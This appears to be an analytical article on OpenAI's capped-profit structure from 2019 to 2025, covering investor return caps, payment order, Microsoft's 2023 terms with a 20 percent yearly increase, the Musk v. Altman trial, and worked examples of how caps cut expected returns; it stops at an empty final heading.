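# Investor objections to OpenAI's capped-profit terms and nonprofit control

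## The company that investors bought into from 2019

OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity. In March 2019 the charity created a for-profit arm to raise money from investors, on terms that ordinary companies do not set. Investors bought a capped claim on future profits, got no vote on the board, and agreed in writing that OpenAI's mission came before their returns. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The arrangement lasted until October 28, 2025, when OpenAI exchanged these claims for ordinary stock.

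Some months before the exchange, OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general of California that many potential investors in recent funding rounds had declined to invest because of the company's structure (*Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). That may well be true, but the lawyers were defending a plan to change the structure, and the claim is hard to judge without knowing what those investors were offered.

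### Why a charity took on investors

The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware corporation with the tax status of a charity. A charity has no owners, so it can accept gifts but cannot sell shares in itself. The founders, who included Sam Altman (later its chief executive), Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk, expected donations to be enough for the time being. According to OpenAI's answer to a lawsuit Musk later brought (OpenAI, 2025), Musk had doubts at the time and suggested that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. In the same filing, OpenAI alleged that Musk persuaded his co-founders to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, promised to cover whatever others did not give, and never came close to doing so.

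Even the full billion dollars would not have been enough. OpenAI's early program for playing the video game Dota kept improving as researchers gave the same general learning algorithm more computing power. If AI in general worked that way, progress would depend heavily on how much computing power a laboratory could afford, and OpenAI's leaders came to expect costs of billions of dollars a year. By 2018, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever estimated that developing AGI would cost $10 billion. OpenAI also faced pressure over pay because it was competing for a small pool of researchers against companies that could offer them stock. Musk himself hired one of its engineers away to Tesla.

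Both of these accounts date from 2025, when OpenAI had strong reason to present the for-profit arm as a necessity. But OpenAI (2019) gave much the same explanation in the post that announced the change, so the explanation was at least not invented later. OpenAI wrote that it would need to invest billions in cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance between raising capital and serving the mission. OpenAI's lawyers often cite the fact that its GPT-3 model of 2020 took over 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier. That is weaker evidence for the decision itself, because it confirms a forecast that the board had already acted on.

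In 2017, the founders discussed a different structure, a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would hold a majority interest. He would have appointed four members of a 12-seat board, and each of the other three founders would have had one seat, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, which covered his testimony. Musk told jurors that he expected his majority to shrink quickly as new investors came in. His co-founders objected, and Sutskever wrote to him that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk left the board in February 2018. The quarrel probably influenced the structure OpenAI later adopted, since that structure gave no investor a route to control.

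It also left OpenAI without a patron. Vinod Khosla, whose venture firm joined the first round, told Fortune (2026) that Altman had to look for money elsewhere: "There was no other source." Khosla is not a neutral witness, since he invested on the terms that resulted. Still, his account fits Fortune's (2025) reporting that Microsoft and other backers would not donate billions and wanted the prospect of a financial return.

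### What OpenAI sold them

The new entity was OpenAI LP, a limited partnership. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and share the profits without managing anything. Investors and employees were the limited partners, and the nonprofit was in charge. OpenAI called the hybrid a "capped-profit" company. Its operating agreement set the company's purpose, who ran it and what it owed each investor. This contract was strictly a partnership agreement until the company became a limited liability company (LLC) in 2023.

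Under that contract, each investor had a return cap, a limit on total payouts stated as a multiple of the sum invested. OpenAI negotiated the multiple with each investor in advance, and for the first round it was 100. TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the plan that someone who put in $10 million would reach the cap only after the investment had returned $1 billion. Any profit left after the company had paid every capped claim went to the nonprofit, whose right to it is called the residual interest.

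Conventional equity is ordinary stock, which gives its holder a share of the company with no upper limit on its value. *Our structure*, OpenAI's current account of its organization, describes it as stock in which all holders participate proportionally in any increase in value. If the company becomes a thousand times more valuable, so does the holding, provided the company issues no new shares. A capped claim rises with the company's profits only until it reaches the cap. Once the investor has received that amount, the company owes nothing more, as with a repaid debt.

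The cap on returns was a distant concern for the first investors. OpenAI LP had around 100 employees and no commercial product, and it said publicly that it hoped to work out how to generate a return only once it had created safe AGI. In 2019 TechCrunch reported a worry that the cap was so high that OpenAI might end up no different from any other AI startup, which was nearly the opposite of the objection investors later raised. Late-stage investors, by contrast, buy in when a company is already highly valued, expect a lower multiple, and want firmer rights in exchange. OpenAI had said from the start that later rounds would probably have lower caps.

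### Who was in charge and who held claims

The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership in which investors held their interests. The nonprofit owned a managing entity, OpenAI GP, L.L.C., which ran the partnership. In March 2019 the board had eight members: Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, who worked for OpenAI, and five people who did not. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors might conflict with the mission, and OpenAI counted decisions about payouts among these.

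OpenAI formed a new company, OpenAI Global, LLC, in December 2022, and the old partnership became OpenAI OpCo, LLC the following month. Investors' interests moved to OpenAI Global, according to *Musk v Altman 4:24-cv-04722*, an unofficial digest of the court filings in Musk's lawsuit. The digest says Microsoft held its interest in OpenAI Global directly, while other holders held theirs through two holding companies. The digest is a secondary source and less reliable than the filings themselves. Nothing in it suggests that the reorganization weakened the nonprofit's control.

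Several quite different groups held claims under this structure:

- The first-round investors included Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman also sat on the nonprofit's board, though OpenAI did not present the seat as something that came with the money.
- Microsoft put in $1 billion in 2019, as part of a deal to supply OpenAI with computing power. By the digest's count its investments had reached $13.75 billion by the end of 2024.
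- Employees held capped interests too, as a substitute for the stock that a startup would have offered them. From 2023 a company named Aestas, LLC held interests on their behalf.
- Venture funds and other financial investors bought in later, when OpenAI already had a product and a high price. They are the late-stage investors whose objections matter most here, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in a single round in October 2024.
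- The nonprofit held two claims of its own. In 2019 it transferred assets to the new company and took a capped stake in return, at a value based on an independent appraisal. The residual interest came on top of that.

Even Microsoft, the largest of these investors, had little formal say. It never held a voting seat on the nonprofit's board. It had a nonvoting observer there for less than a year, until July 2024, and OpenAI told the attorney general that the observer took no part in discussions that could create a conflict.

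### How the terms compared with an ordinary deal

The middle column of this table describes common practice for late-stage investors in private technology companies, though individual deals vary.

| | Usual late-stage terms | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Upside | Stock with no ceiling on its value | A share of profits up to a negotiated multiple, with the remainder going to the nonprofit |
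| Voice | Votes as a stockholder and, for a large investor, often a board seat | No vote on the nonprofit's board |
| Directors' duties | To the corporation and its stockholders | To the mission first, even at investors' expense |
| Getting money out | Sale of the company or a stock market listing | Payouts that directors without a stake had to approve, and no ordinary stock to list |

Investors in technology companies often accept weak voting rights when founders keep control through special shares. Those founders usually get richer when the other stockholders do, which gives outsiders some comfort. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI instead owed its duty to a mission, and its only uncapped financial interest was in whatever remained after investors' claims had been paid. Many investors still thought the risk worth taking, though they were relying on the judgement of a charity's directors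 as well as on the technology.

The structure was also unfamiliar to investors. OpenAI's lawyers complained in 2025 that it did not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". A fund manager who knows how to value stock has to learn how to value a claim whose worth depends on its own cap, the size of everyone else's claims, and a board's willingness to pay. That takes time and legal fees, even for someone who doesn't object to the mission.

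### How the terms became public, and the Musk case

Outsiders learned of these terms in pieces. The 2019 post disclosed the 100-fold cap and reproduced two provisions from the investors' paperwork, including the large purple box at the start of every agreement. Press reports revealed later changes. Much of the rest came out through *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity he had helped to fund. He filed it in August 2024, according to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), and the trial ran for three weeks in April and May 2026. One exhibit listed early investors, including the University of Michigan, which had invested $20 million.

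Court exhibits are very strong evidence of what investors signed, but much weaker evidence of why others refused to sign. The pleadings on both sides are advocacy, and OpenAI's statements about lost investors come from a company that wanted new terms.

Shortly before the trial, Musk's lawyers dropped 24 of his 26 claims, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found after about two hours that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, along with one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit (The Decoder, 2026), but news coverage so far does not show that he has filed an appeal or that a court has decided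 one.

Late-stage investors had reason to object to four features of the deal. Their profits were capped, and the operating agreement included a warning that it would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. The nonprofit had the right to put its mission ahead of their profits. They also had to rely on a small, fragile board, and those who had invested billions of dollars had no vote when it removed the chief executive in November 2023.

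## The cap on what each investor could earn

The objection to the profit cap is the easiest to quantify. The contract expressed each investor's cap, a multiple of their investment, as a dollar figure called the target redemption amount. An investor who put in $10 million under a 20-times cap had a target of $200 million, and every payout counted toward it.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared an investor's capped claim to a bond. He argued in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that a normal company has an infinite obligation to its shareholders, while OpenAI's obligation was finite and would end once paid. The comparison fits how the claim ends, but it could mislead about the risk. A borrower owes its bondholders fixed payments on fixed dates, and they can go to court if it misses one. OpenAI's investors had no payment dates and could lose everything,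 as stockholders can, even though their returns were capped.

### A different multiple for each investor

OpenAI's 100-times cap applied only to its first round of investors, and OpenAI described the figure as "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It negotiated every later cap separately. Many accounts still describe a single cap for all investors. As late as May 2025, a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2025) referred to OpenAI removing "its 100x cap on profits".

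The later caps were much lower. Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein in *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power* (2021) that the cap had started at 100 times but had come down every time OpenAI raised more money and was in "single digits now". He was apparently talking about the terms for new investments, since nothing suggests that OpenAI lowered the caps on earlier ones. Microsoft's terms fit his description. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported that Microsoft had a target of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, which is roughly seven times.

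Sutskever explained the decline by saying that OpenAI needed a large cap to attract its first investors and could offer less as it succeeded. Staff who joined earlier also had higher caps. Founders who held equity were capped too, and Altman had no equity. Higher caps for earlier investors seem reasonable, because someone who invests before there is a product runs a much greater risk of losing everything. But OpenAI did not publish the multiples it gave later investors, so little is publicly known about the cap a particular venture fund accepted in 2023 or 2024.

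### The first investors

More is known about the first round from an exhibit in the *Musk v. Altman* trial. The Next Web's *The University of Michigan invested 20 million dollars in OpenAI* gives the sums in the table below, all invested before Microsoft put in its first billion dollars. The article reports a target only for Michigan. The other figures in the last column come from applying the 100-times cap.

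| Investor | Sum invested | Most it could receive |
|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | $50 million | $5 billion |
| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation) | $50 million | $5 billion |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion |
| A fund of Y Combinator, the startup accelerator Altman once ran | $10 million | $1 billion |
| A trust of the engineer Paul Buchheit | $3 million | $300 million |

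These five investors put in $133 million between them, and OpenAI could have owed them at most $13.3 billion.

The Michigan line attracted the most attention in the press. Its $2 billion figure was the ceiling that the university accepted when it invested, and it did not depend on how OpenAI performed afterward. Some of the coverage misread it as the value of the stake. The Next Web reported that the stake "is now worth" $2 billion, and the Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer* gave the same figure as its estimated worth at a stock market listing. The Next Web also wrongly suggested that without the 2025 restructuring the money would have remained a contribution to a nonprofit, when Michigan had in fact bought a claim on the profits of the capped-profit company. The investment itself is not in doubt, since Fortune (2023) found through public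 records that the university had invested directly in OpenAI, more than two years before the trial.

These investors probably worried less about the cap than about losing their whole investment. In an interview reported in *He wanted to be CEO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Khosla told Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, that he had invested at a $1 billion valuation and that the investment was twice the size of his next-largest initial bet in 40 years. He sent his own investors a letter apologizing and admitting how foolhardy the deal looked. An investor in that position is unlikely to have argued much about limits on returns above the first $5 billion.

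Even so, an early investor could have reached the cap. By March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. If Khosla had bought ordinary stock in 2019, it would have been worth more than 100 times what he paid, unless sales of new shares had diluted his stake by more than 88 percent. Early startup investors are usually diluted less than that.

### The order of payment

A cap limits how much an investor can receive, but the order of payment affects when, and whether, the investor is paid. The best public account of that order comes from Fortune (2023), whose reporters saw documents for the investment Microsoft was negotiating in January 2023. A group called "first close partners" would recover their original investment before anyone else. The reporters could not tell whether this group was Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation or some later set of investors. After the group recovered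 its investment, 75 percent of profits would go to Microsoft until it had recovered its own. The nonprofit's residual interest came after every capped claim.

A place further back matters because OpenAI's profits could disappear before those investors recover their money. Suppose that OpenAI had $4 billion of profit a year to distribute (an invented figure) and that Microsoft had $13 billion to recover. Microsoft would take $3 billion a year and recover its money in a little over four years, while everyone else shared the other $1 billion a year. If a competitor eliminated OpenAI's profits after the fourth year, Microsoft would have recovered $12 billion of its $13 billion, but a venture fund further back might have received only a small part of its money.

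Delay also does more damage to a capped claim than to stock. A stockholder's shares may keep growing in value without limit during the wait, while the capped investor's maximum payout stays the same. Six times the investment is a return of about 25 percent a year if paid after eight years, but less than 13 percent if paid after 15. OpenAI later agreed to raise unpaid targets by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have removed much of this problem.

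In early 2023, investors looked likely to wait a long time for their returns. The documents projected a loss of more than $508 million for 2022, and Fortune suggested that venture investors might get their money sooner by selling their interests to someone else. A sale could have shortened the wait, but the buyer would have taken the cap into account when setting a price, since it would have applied to them too.

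### What a cap does to the expected return

An investor who is weighing a risky deal can multiply each possible return by its probability and add up the results. With a cap, any return above the ceiling counts only as the ceiling. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and would return *r*ᵢ times the investment, and the cap is *c*, then:

expected return = sum over all outcomes of *p*ᵢ × min(*r*ᵢ, *c*)

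Suppose a hypothetical startup has a 60 percent chance of returning nothing, a 30 percent chance of returning 3 times the investment and a 10 percent chance of returning 30 times. Without a cap, the expected return is 0 + 0.9 + 3.0, or 3.9 times the investment. With a 6-times cap, the last outcome returns 6 times instead of 30, and the expected return falls to 0 + 0.9 + 0.6, or 1.5 times.

| Cap | Expected return in the invented example |
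|---|---|
| None | 3.9 times |
| 100 times | 3.9 times |
| 20 times | 2.9 times |
| 10 times | 1.9 times |
| 6 times | 1.5 times |

The 6-times cap affects an outcome with only a one-in-ten chance, but it removes more than 60 percent of the expected return. If the money came back after eight years, the expected return would be between 18 and 19 percent a year without the cap (3.9 times the investment) and about 5 percent a year with it. Five percent is not much more than US government bonds paid in 2024, and the investor would still have a 60 percent chance of losing everything.

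A lower price would only partly make up for the cap. Without a cap, halving the price doubles the return in every outcome, which in the example would raise the expected return from 3.9 times the investment to 7.8. With a 6-times cap, halving the price raises the expected return only to 2.4. A further discount would not help, because both good outcomes would already have reached the cap, which is a multiple of what the investor pays. An investor who needed an expected return of 3 times would have to bargain for a higher cap, which would be 21 times at the original price.

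Venture funds are especially sensitive to a cap on returns because they rely on a few very large successes to make up for many disappointments. According to podcast notes published by SaaStr, a site for people who build and fund software companies, two-thirds of investments in Series B rounds, usually a startup's second large round of venture funding, return less than twice the money invested. Podcast notes are weak evidence for the exact figure, but few people in the industry would dispute the general pattern.

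A hypothetical fund puts equal sums into 30 companies. Twenty return half the money, nine return 3 times, and one returns 50 times, so the fund returns 2.9 times what it invested. If the best investment were capped at 6 times, the fund would return 1.4 times, which would disappoint most of its investors after ten years. The manager cannot know in advance which company will do best, and so wants every company in the fund to have the chance of a very large return. An investment in OpenAI under a single-digit cap could still be lost entirely, but it could no longer make up for many other losses.

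Unlike a venture fund, Microsoft also earned money by selling computing power to OpenAI, and this income did not count toward its cap. Altman told Klein that Microsoft's first $1 billion arrived in cash and that OpenAI spent most of it on computing, at least some of it bought from Microsoft. The additional income may be part of the reason Microsoft accepted a cap of about seven times its investment.

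### Would a cap have affected a late buyer?

The cap might not have reduced what a late-stage investor received, because a company that is already very valuable has less room to multiply in value than the startup in the example.

Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as The Next Web reported. Without the new money, the company was worth $730 billion, or 4.6 times the earlier figure. Individual holders gained less than that because OpenAI also issued other shares between the two dates, which reduced the percentage of the company that each existing holder owned. If this dilution was between 15 and 25 percent, which is a plausible guess, an October 2024 buyer's stake was worth about 3.5 to 4 times its purchase price on paper.

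By March 2026, a 3-times cap would have limited the buyer's return, but a 6-times cap would not have. To reach 6 times, the buyer would have needed OpenAI to be worth roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.5 trillion, assuming no further dilution. That is not far above the $1 trillion that The Next Web mentioned as a possible value at a stock market listing. Less than two years after investing, a fund that expected to hold its stake for eight or ten years had good reason to take seriously the possibility of reaching a 6-times cap.

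This comparison probably overstates the value of the capped claim. By 2026 OpenAI's investors held ordinary stock with no cap on returns, and the $852 billion valuation is based on the price of that stock. Nobody would have paid as much for a claim that had already gained most of what its cap allowed. The gain is also on paper, whereas the cap applied to money paid out.

How strict a cap is depends as much on the valuation at which the investor bought as on the multiple. Ignoring dilution, a 100-times cap agreed at a $1 billion valuation starts to bind when the company is worth $100 billion, while a 6-times cap agreed at $157 billion starts to bind at $942 billion. By this measure, the first investors would have reached their cap long before the later ones, despite their higher multiple.

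The startup example therefore overstates what a typical late-stage investor stood to lose. A return of 30 times on a $157 billion company would make it worth $4.7 trillion, and a late-stage investor might put the chance of that below 10 percent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the investor sees a 25 percent chance of getting half the money back, a 60 percent chance of doubling it and a 15 percent chance of making 8 times. The expected return is about 2.5 times without a cap and 2.2 times with a 6-times cap, so the cap reduces the expected return by around 12 percent. An investor would have reason to bargain over that reduction, but it would not normally ruin a deal.

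How serious the objection is therefore depends heavily on what the investor believes about AGI. A 6-times cap at that price cost little to people who expected OpenAI to become an ordinary large software company, and cost the most to those who accepted OpenAI's own account of how much its technology might be worth.

### The case for capping returns

OpenAI's leaders meant the cap to cost investors a lot of money if the company became enormously successful. In 2019 Altman told an interviewer that a successful OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", and that it was not acceptable for one group of investors to have that. (A light cone includes every place and time that anything starting from here could reach.) *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues, 2025) dates the remark to 2020, but its footnote leads to a recording from May 2019, two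 months after OpenAI announced the cap. In that open letter, Hedley and colleagues asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from taking control away from the nonprofit, and listed the profit caps among the safeguards worth keeping.

In the invented startup, the cap lowers the investor's expected return from 3.9 to 1.5 times the investment, and the other 2.4 goes to the nonprofit once the company has paid everyone else. The cap was meant to give the public a claim on the profits if AI made somebody extraordinarily rich, which is also when many other people might need the money, for instance because they had lost their jobs. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and employees. On that forecast, almost all of that value would have gone to the nonprofit.

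Altman also defended the cap as a check on the company's own behavior. He told Klein that he was very nervous about the incentive for unlimited profit. He argued that well-meaning people trying to push a number up can end up doing strange things, and he did not want that to happen around very powerful AI. This argument is weaker than the one about sharing the gains, because a cap doesn't change anyone's incentives until investors are close to reaching it. Altman would presumably have answered that a company with powerful AI would get there quickly, since he thought the cap would be "somewhat trivial to hit" in that case.

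A generous cap costs investors very little unless the company succeeds enormously. The 100-times cap takes nothing away in the startup example, and a first-round investor who reached it would have had few complaints. This defense of the cap works well for the 2019 cap, but much less well for a fund that was offered a single-digit multiple on a stake it meant to hold for a decade.

In the 2021 interview, Altman said OpenAI had already worked out how public ownership would function after investors had received a certain return, and that "the ink is dry on that". Two years later, he described the caps as "binding legal commitments" in written testimony to the US Senate, which Hedley and colleagues quote.

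### Altman's case for dropping the caps

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman announced that OpenAI would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He wrote that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not in a world with many great AGI companies. He did not explain why, but presumably he reasoned that a company with no serious rival could collect an enormous share of the world's wealth, so somebody has to decide in advance who gets it. If several companies compete, they will push one another's prices down, and the extreme profits that the cap was meant to capture may never appear.

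Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* replied the same day that the caps should not matter to anyone if OpenAI was no longer heading for trillion-dollar profits. It argued that investors who pressed for the caps' removal must have thought there was an appreciable chance of exceeding them. The newsletter also found it hard to believe that the structure's complexity put investors off more than the caps did.

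This is a good reply, but it proves less than it may seem to, because an investor can object to a cap without expecting to exceed it. In the startup example, the 6-times cap has a 90 percent chance of making no difference, yet it removes most of the expected return. So investors could have been right to care about the cap even if Altman was right that extreme profits had become unlikely. But in that case the nonprofit's claim on those profits was still valuable, and competition was not a reason to give it up cheaply.

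OpenAI's later valuation also counts against Altman's premise. In March 2026, investors valued the company at $852 billion even though it had plenty of capable rivals. That is more than eight times the valuation at which the first-round cap would start to limit returns, ignoring dilution. The older caps therefore still mattered, even though competition may well have ruled out OpenAI capturing the "light cone of all future value".

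Altman's argument is more convincing if it is about competition for investors' money. A company that looks like the only one with a serious chance of building AGI can insist on unusual terms, because anyone who wants a share of the profits has to accept them. Once there are several such companies, investors can compare offers. OpenAI itself said in a court filing, quoted by Hedley and colleagues, that every one of its significant competitors had a familiar corporate structure and could offer conventional equity. A fund that could buy uncapped stock in a rival had little reason to accept a cap from OpenAI, unless OpenAI was cheaper or much more likely to win.

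That would explain why OpenAI wanted to offer ordinary stock to new investors. It does much less to explain why, in October 2025, OpenAI also lifted the cap for people who had already invested under one, beyond the convenience of having everyone hold the same kind of stock.

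## The 2023 terms and the 20 percent yearly increase

OpenAI began loosening the cap almost three years before removing it. When Microsoft agreed in January 2023 to invest another $10 billion, OpenAI promised that the unpaid part of Microsoft's target would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025 until it was paid in full. At that rate, a sum doubles in a little under four years. The increase partly met investors' objection to the cap, but most of its cost would have fallen on the nonprofit's residual interest.

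### What OpenAI promised Microsoft

On January 23, Fortune (2023) reported Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI and noted that the company had already invested in 2019 and 2021. The earlier investments came to $3 billion, and the new one brought the total to $13 billion. Two days later, *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) described the terms from documents that Fortune had seen. Microsoft would receive 75 percent of profits until it recovered its $13 billion, then 49 percent until it reached $92 billion. Other investors and employees would share another 49 percent until they had received about $150 billion. *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say* (Mathews and Kahn, 2023) cited a report by the news site Semafor that the last 2 percent was for the nonprofit.

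On these percentages, OpenAI would have had to distribute about $17 billion in profit for Microsoft to recover its investment, and another $161 billion for Microsoft to collect the rest of the $92 billion. OpenAI was then forecasting revenue of $200 million for 2023, and the documents gave no date for a first profit. The $92 billion was a ceiling that Microsoft would have reached only if OpenAI had become one of the most profitable companies in the world, though some coverage of the later trial treated it as a return that Microsoft expected to make.

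Besides the capped claim, Microsoft received an exclusive license to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, according to testimony by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, in *Musk v. Altman* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Michael Wetter, its head of corporate development, testified that Microsoft had recognized $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by September 2025 (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Microsoft could also veto certain transactions, although Wetter said that all the limited partners had rights over major decisions (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Because Microsoft had these rights and income from cloud computing, its willingness to sign is weak evidence that the capped claim was attractive in itself.

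### What is known about the increase

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collected these reports, pointed out that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. Altman assured the Senate in writing that the caps were binding. This was accurate, since a rising cap is still a limit, but few senators would have guessed that the limit might double every four years.

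Nadella confirmed the yearly increase on May 11, 2026, when Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned him about a memo that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent to the company's board in January 2023. The increase was in a footnote, according to GeekWire, whose reporter followed the hearing on the court's audio stream. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) gave the fullest account of the terms: a target redemption amount of $92 billion, adjusted for inflation, with an additional 20 percent a year from 2025 until OpenAI had met the target. Nadella confirmed the $92 billion figure too. The memo is very good evidence of Microsoft's terms because the company had no obvious reason to mislead its own directors about what OpenAI owed it.

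The details of the increase are less clear, because the trial coverage does not reproduce the clause. Molo said the increases would more than double the $92 billion in less than four years, which is consistent with compounding. Four yearly increases of 20 percent add 107 percent if they compound, but only 80 percent if each is calculated on the original sum.

The 20 percent increase probably applied only to the amount Microsoft had not yet received, since it was to stop once OpenAI had met the target. It could instead have applied to the whole target, even after OpenAI had paid part of it. If Microsoft had received $12 billion of its $92 billion target, the next increase would be $16 billion on the first reading and $18.4 billion on the second. The difference matters only after large payouts, which OpenAI was in no position to make. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, testified in May 2026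 that the company had never made a profit (Lopatto (2026)).

It is less clear whose claims rose. The memo establishes the increase only for Microsoft. Press reports in 2023 described a general rise in investors' caps, and David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, also spoke of increases for investors in the plural. Other investors therefore probably had the same term. The coverage does not show whether it also applied to employees, the first-round investors or the nonprofit's own capped claim.

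### How quickly the claims would have grown

Schizer estimated that OpenAI owed all holders $275 billion under the 2023 agreement. Kahn's figures are broadly consistent with this, with $92 billion for Microsoft and $150 billion for other investors and employees, or $242 billion in total. The nonprofit's capped claim accounts for about $6 billion of the $33 billion difference. The first-round caps might account for some of the rest, if Kahn left them out of the $150 billion.

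If OpenAI pays nothing, a claim that starts at *U* grows to *U* × 1.2ⁿ after *n* increases. The table ignores inflation. Its last two columns give the total under the narrowest and widest readings of who benefited.

| Increases | Microsoft's target | Total owed if only Microsoft's claim rises | Total owed if every claim rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $275 billion | $275 billion |
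| 1 | $110 billion | $293 billion | $330 billion |
| 2 | $132 billion | $315 billion | $396 billion |
| 4 | $191 billion | $374 billion | $570 billion |
| 6 | $275 billion | $458 billion | $821 billion |

After six increases, OpenAI would have owed Microsoft alone as much as it had originally owed everybody. With inflation at 3 percent a year, the inflation adjustment would have raised Microsoft's target after four increases from $191 billion to about $215 billion.

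At most one of the 20 percent yearly increases can have taken effect, because OpenAI exchanged the capped claims for stock in October 2025. But anyone valuing a claim or the nonprofit's residual interest in 2023 or 2024 had to account for the later increases too.

### What the increase did to the nonprofit's residual interest

The yearly increase raised the amount OpenAI had to distribute before the residual interest would start to pay. Without it, that amount would have stayed at $275 billion, however long the distributions took. OpenAI would have had to pay out 20 percent of the unpaid balance each year just to stop the balance from growing. If every claim rose, that was $55 billion a year on the original total and $114 billion a year on the total after four increases.

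Suppose every claim rises each January, beginning in 2025, and OpenAI distributes nothing until the end of 2029. From then on, it distributes $150 billion at the end of each year, about as much as the world's most profitable companies earned annually in the mid-2020s.

- Without the increase, OpenAI finishes paying the capped claims in 2030, and the nonprofit receives nearly all later profits.
- With the increase, it finishes in 2036, after paying out almost $1.2 trillion on claims that began at $275 billion.

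If OpenAI distributed $100 billion a year instead, it would never pay off the claims. They would total $684 billion after the January 2029 increase, and a $100 billion payment would leave $584 billion, more than the company had owed a year earlier. The nonprofit would still receive payments on its own small capped claim, but the residual interest would be worth nothing unless profits grew.

These examples show a bad outcome for the nonprofit because they assume a long wait and the broadest reading of the clause. The increase would have cost the nonprofit much less if OpenAI had become enormously profitable by 2027, as some of its staff might have hoped. But OpenAI originally promised that the public would get most of the money if it succeeded on a huge scale, and the increase made that depend on OpenAI succeeding quickly as well.

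### What investors gained

The increase compensated investors for waiting. For a fund that wants to earn 20 percent a year, a four-year delay cuts the value of a claim with a fixed cap by about half. If the claim grows by 20 percent a year, the delay costs the fund nothing, provided OpenAI eventually pays. A fund that wants 30 percent a year still loses by waiting, but over four years it loses about 27 percent of the claim's value instead of 65 percent.

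The yearly increase also made the cap less likely to limit investors' returns. If a fund bought in October 2024 under a 3-times cap and benefited from the increase, its cap would have risen to 4.3 times by March 2026, had OpenAI left the structure in place. The holding was probably worth 3.5 to 4 times its purchase price by then, so the raised cap would not have limited the fund's return.

In the example where OpenAI distributes $100 billion a year, investors never reach the cap, so they collect their share of the profits every year as if there were no cap. A cap that rises by 20 percent a year still limits returns if a company becomes extremely profitable within a few years, the case that worried Altman in 2019, but it has almost no effect if the company grows more slowly.

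Musk made a related point when OpenAI's lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits were compatible with a nonprofit. "It depends on how high the cap is," he replied, adding that with a very high cap OpenAI was really a for-profit company (Fortune, 2026). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, and it is stronger when the cap keeps rising.

### What the increase left unsolved

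An increase that applies equally to everyone gives investors as a group no more of the first $275 billion in profits, because that money was already going to holders of capped claims. They benefit only from profits beyond that point, so the increase did not help a late-stage investor who worried that OpenAI would earn only moderate profits. If only some claims rose, investors without the increase could end up worse off than before, because they would share the same profits with holders of larger claims.

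The increase also did not improve an investor's place in the order of payment. Microsoft still came ahead of most other holders, and its target was growing too. Holmes, Drew and Koehn report in *Why Microsoft Will Likely Keep Its Iron Grip on OpenAI's Future Profits* that, shortly before the October 2024 funding round, some investors privately hoped Microsoft would give up its rights to a large share of future profits, which reduced the value of newer investors' holdings. They thought this unlikely because Microsoft could veto any change and its executives had not wanted one as part of that round. This is some of the better evidence that investors disliked the terms, because it comes from people who already had money in the company and not from OpenAI's account of them, but it does not show that anyone refused to invest.

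In early 2023, while Microsoft was completing its deal, venture funds were bidding for interests that OpenAI's staff and other insiders wanted to sell, at a valuation of about $29 billion. People familiar with that sale told Kahn that it was heavily oversubscribed despite Microsoft's financial advantage. This is evidence against any claim that venture investors found the structure simply unacceptable. But the sums were far smaller than $10 billion, and ChatGPT had just become a sensation, so the sale is a poor guide to how investors would view the same terms at a $157 billion valuation.

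Nor did investors get a date of payment. The increase raised the amount due each year without obliging OpenAI to distribute a dollar.

The claim also became harder to value, because its size now depended on when payments were made, on inflation, and on how fast everyone else's claims were growing. Analysts with slightly different forecasts could easily have reached very different prices. If complexity was putting investors off, as OpenAI later said, the 2023 terms made that problem worse.

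### Whether the nonprofit gave up too much

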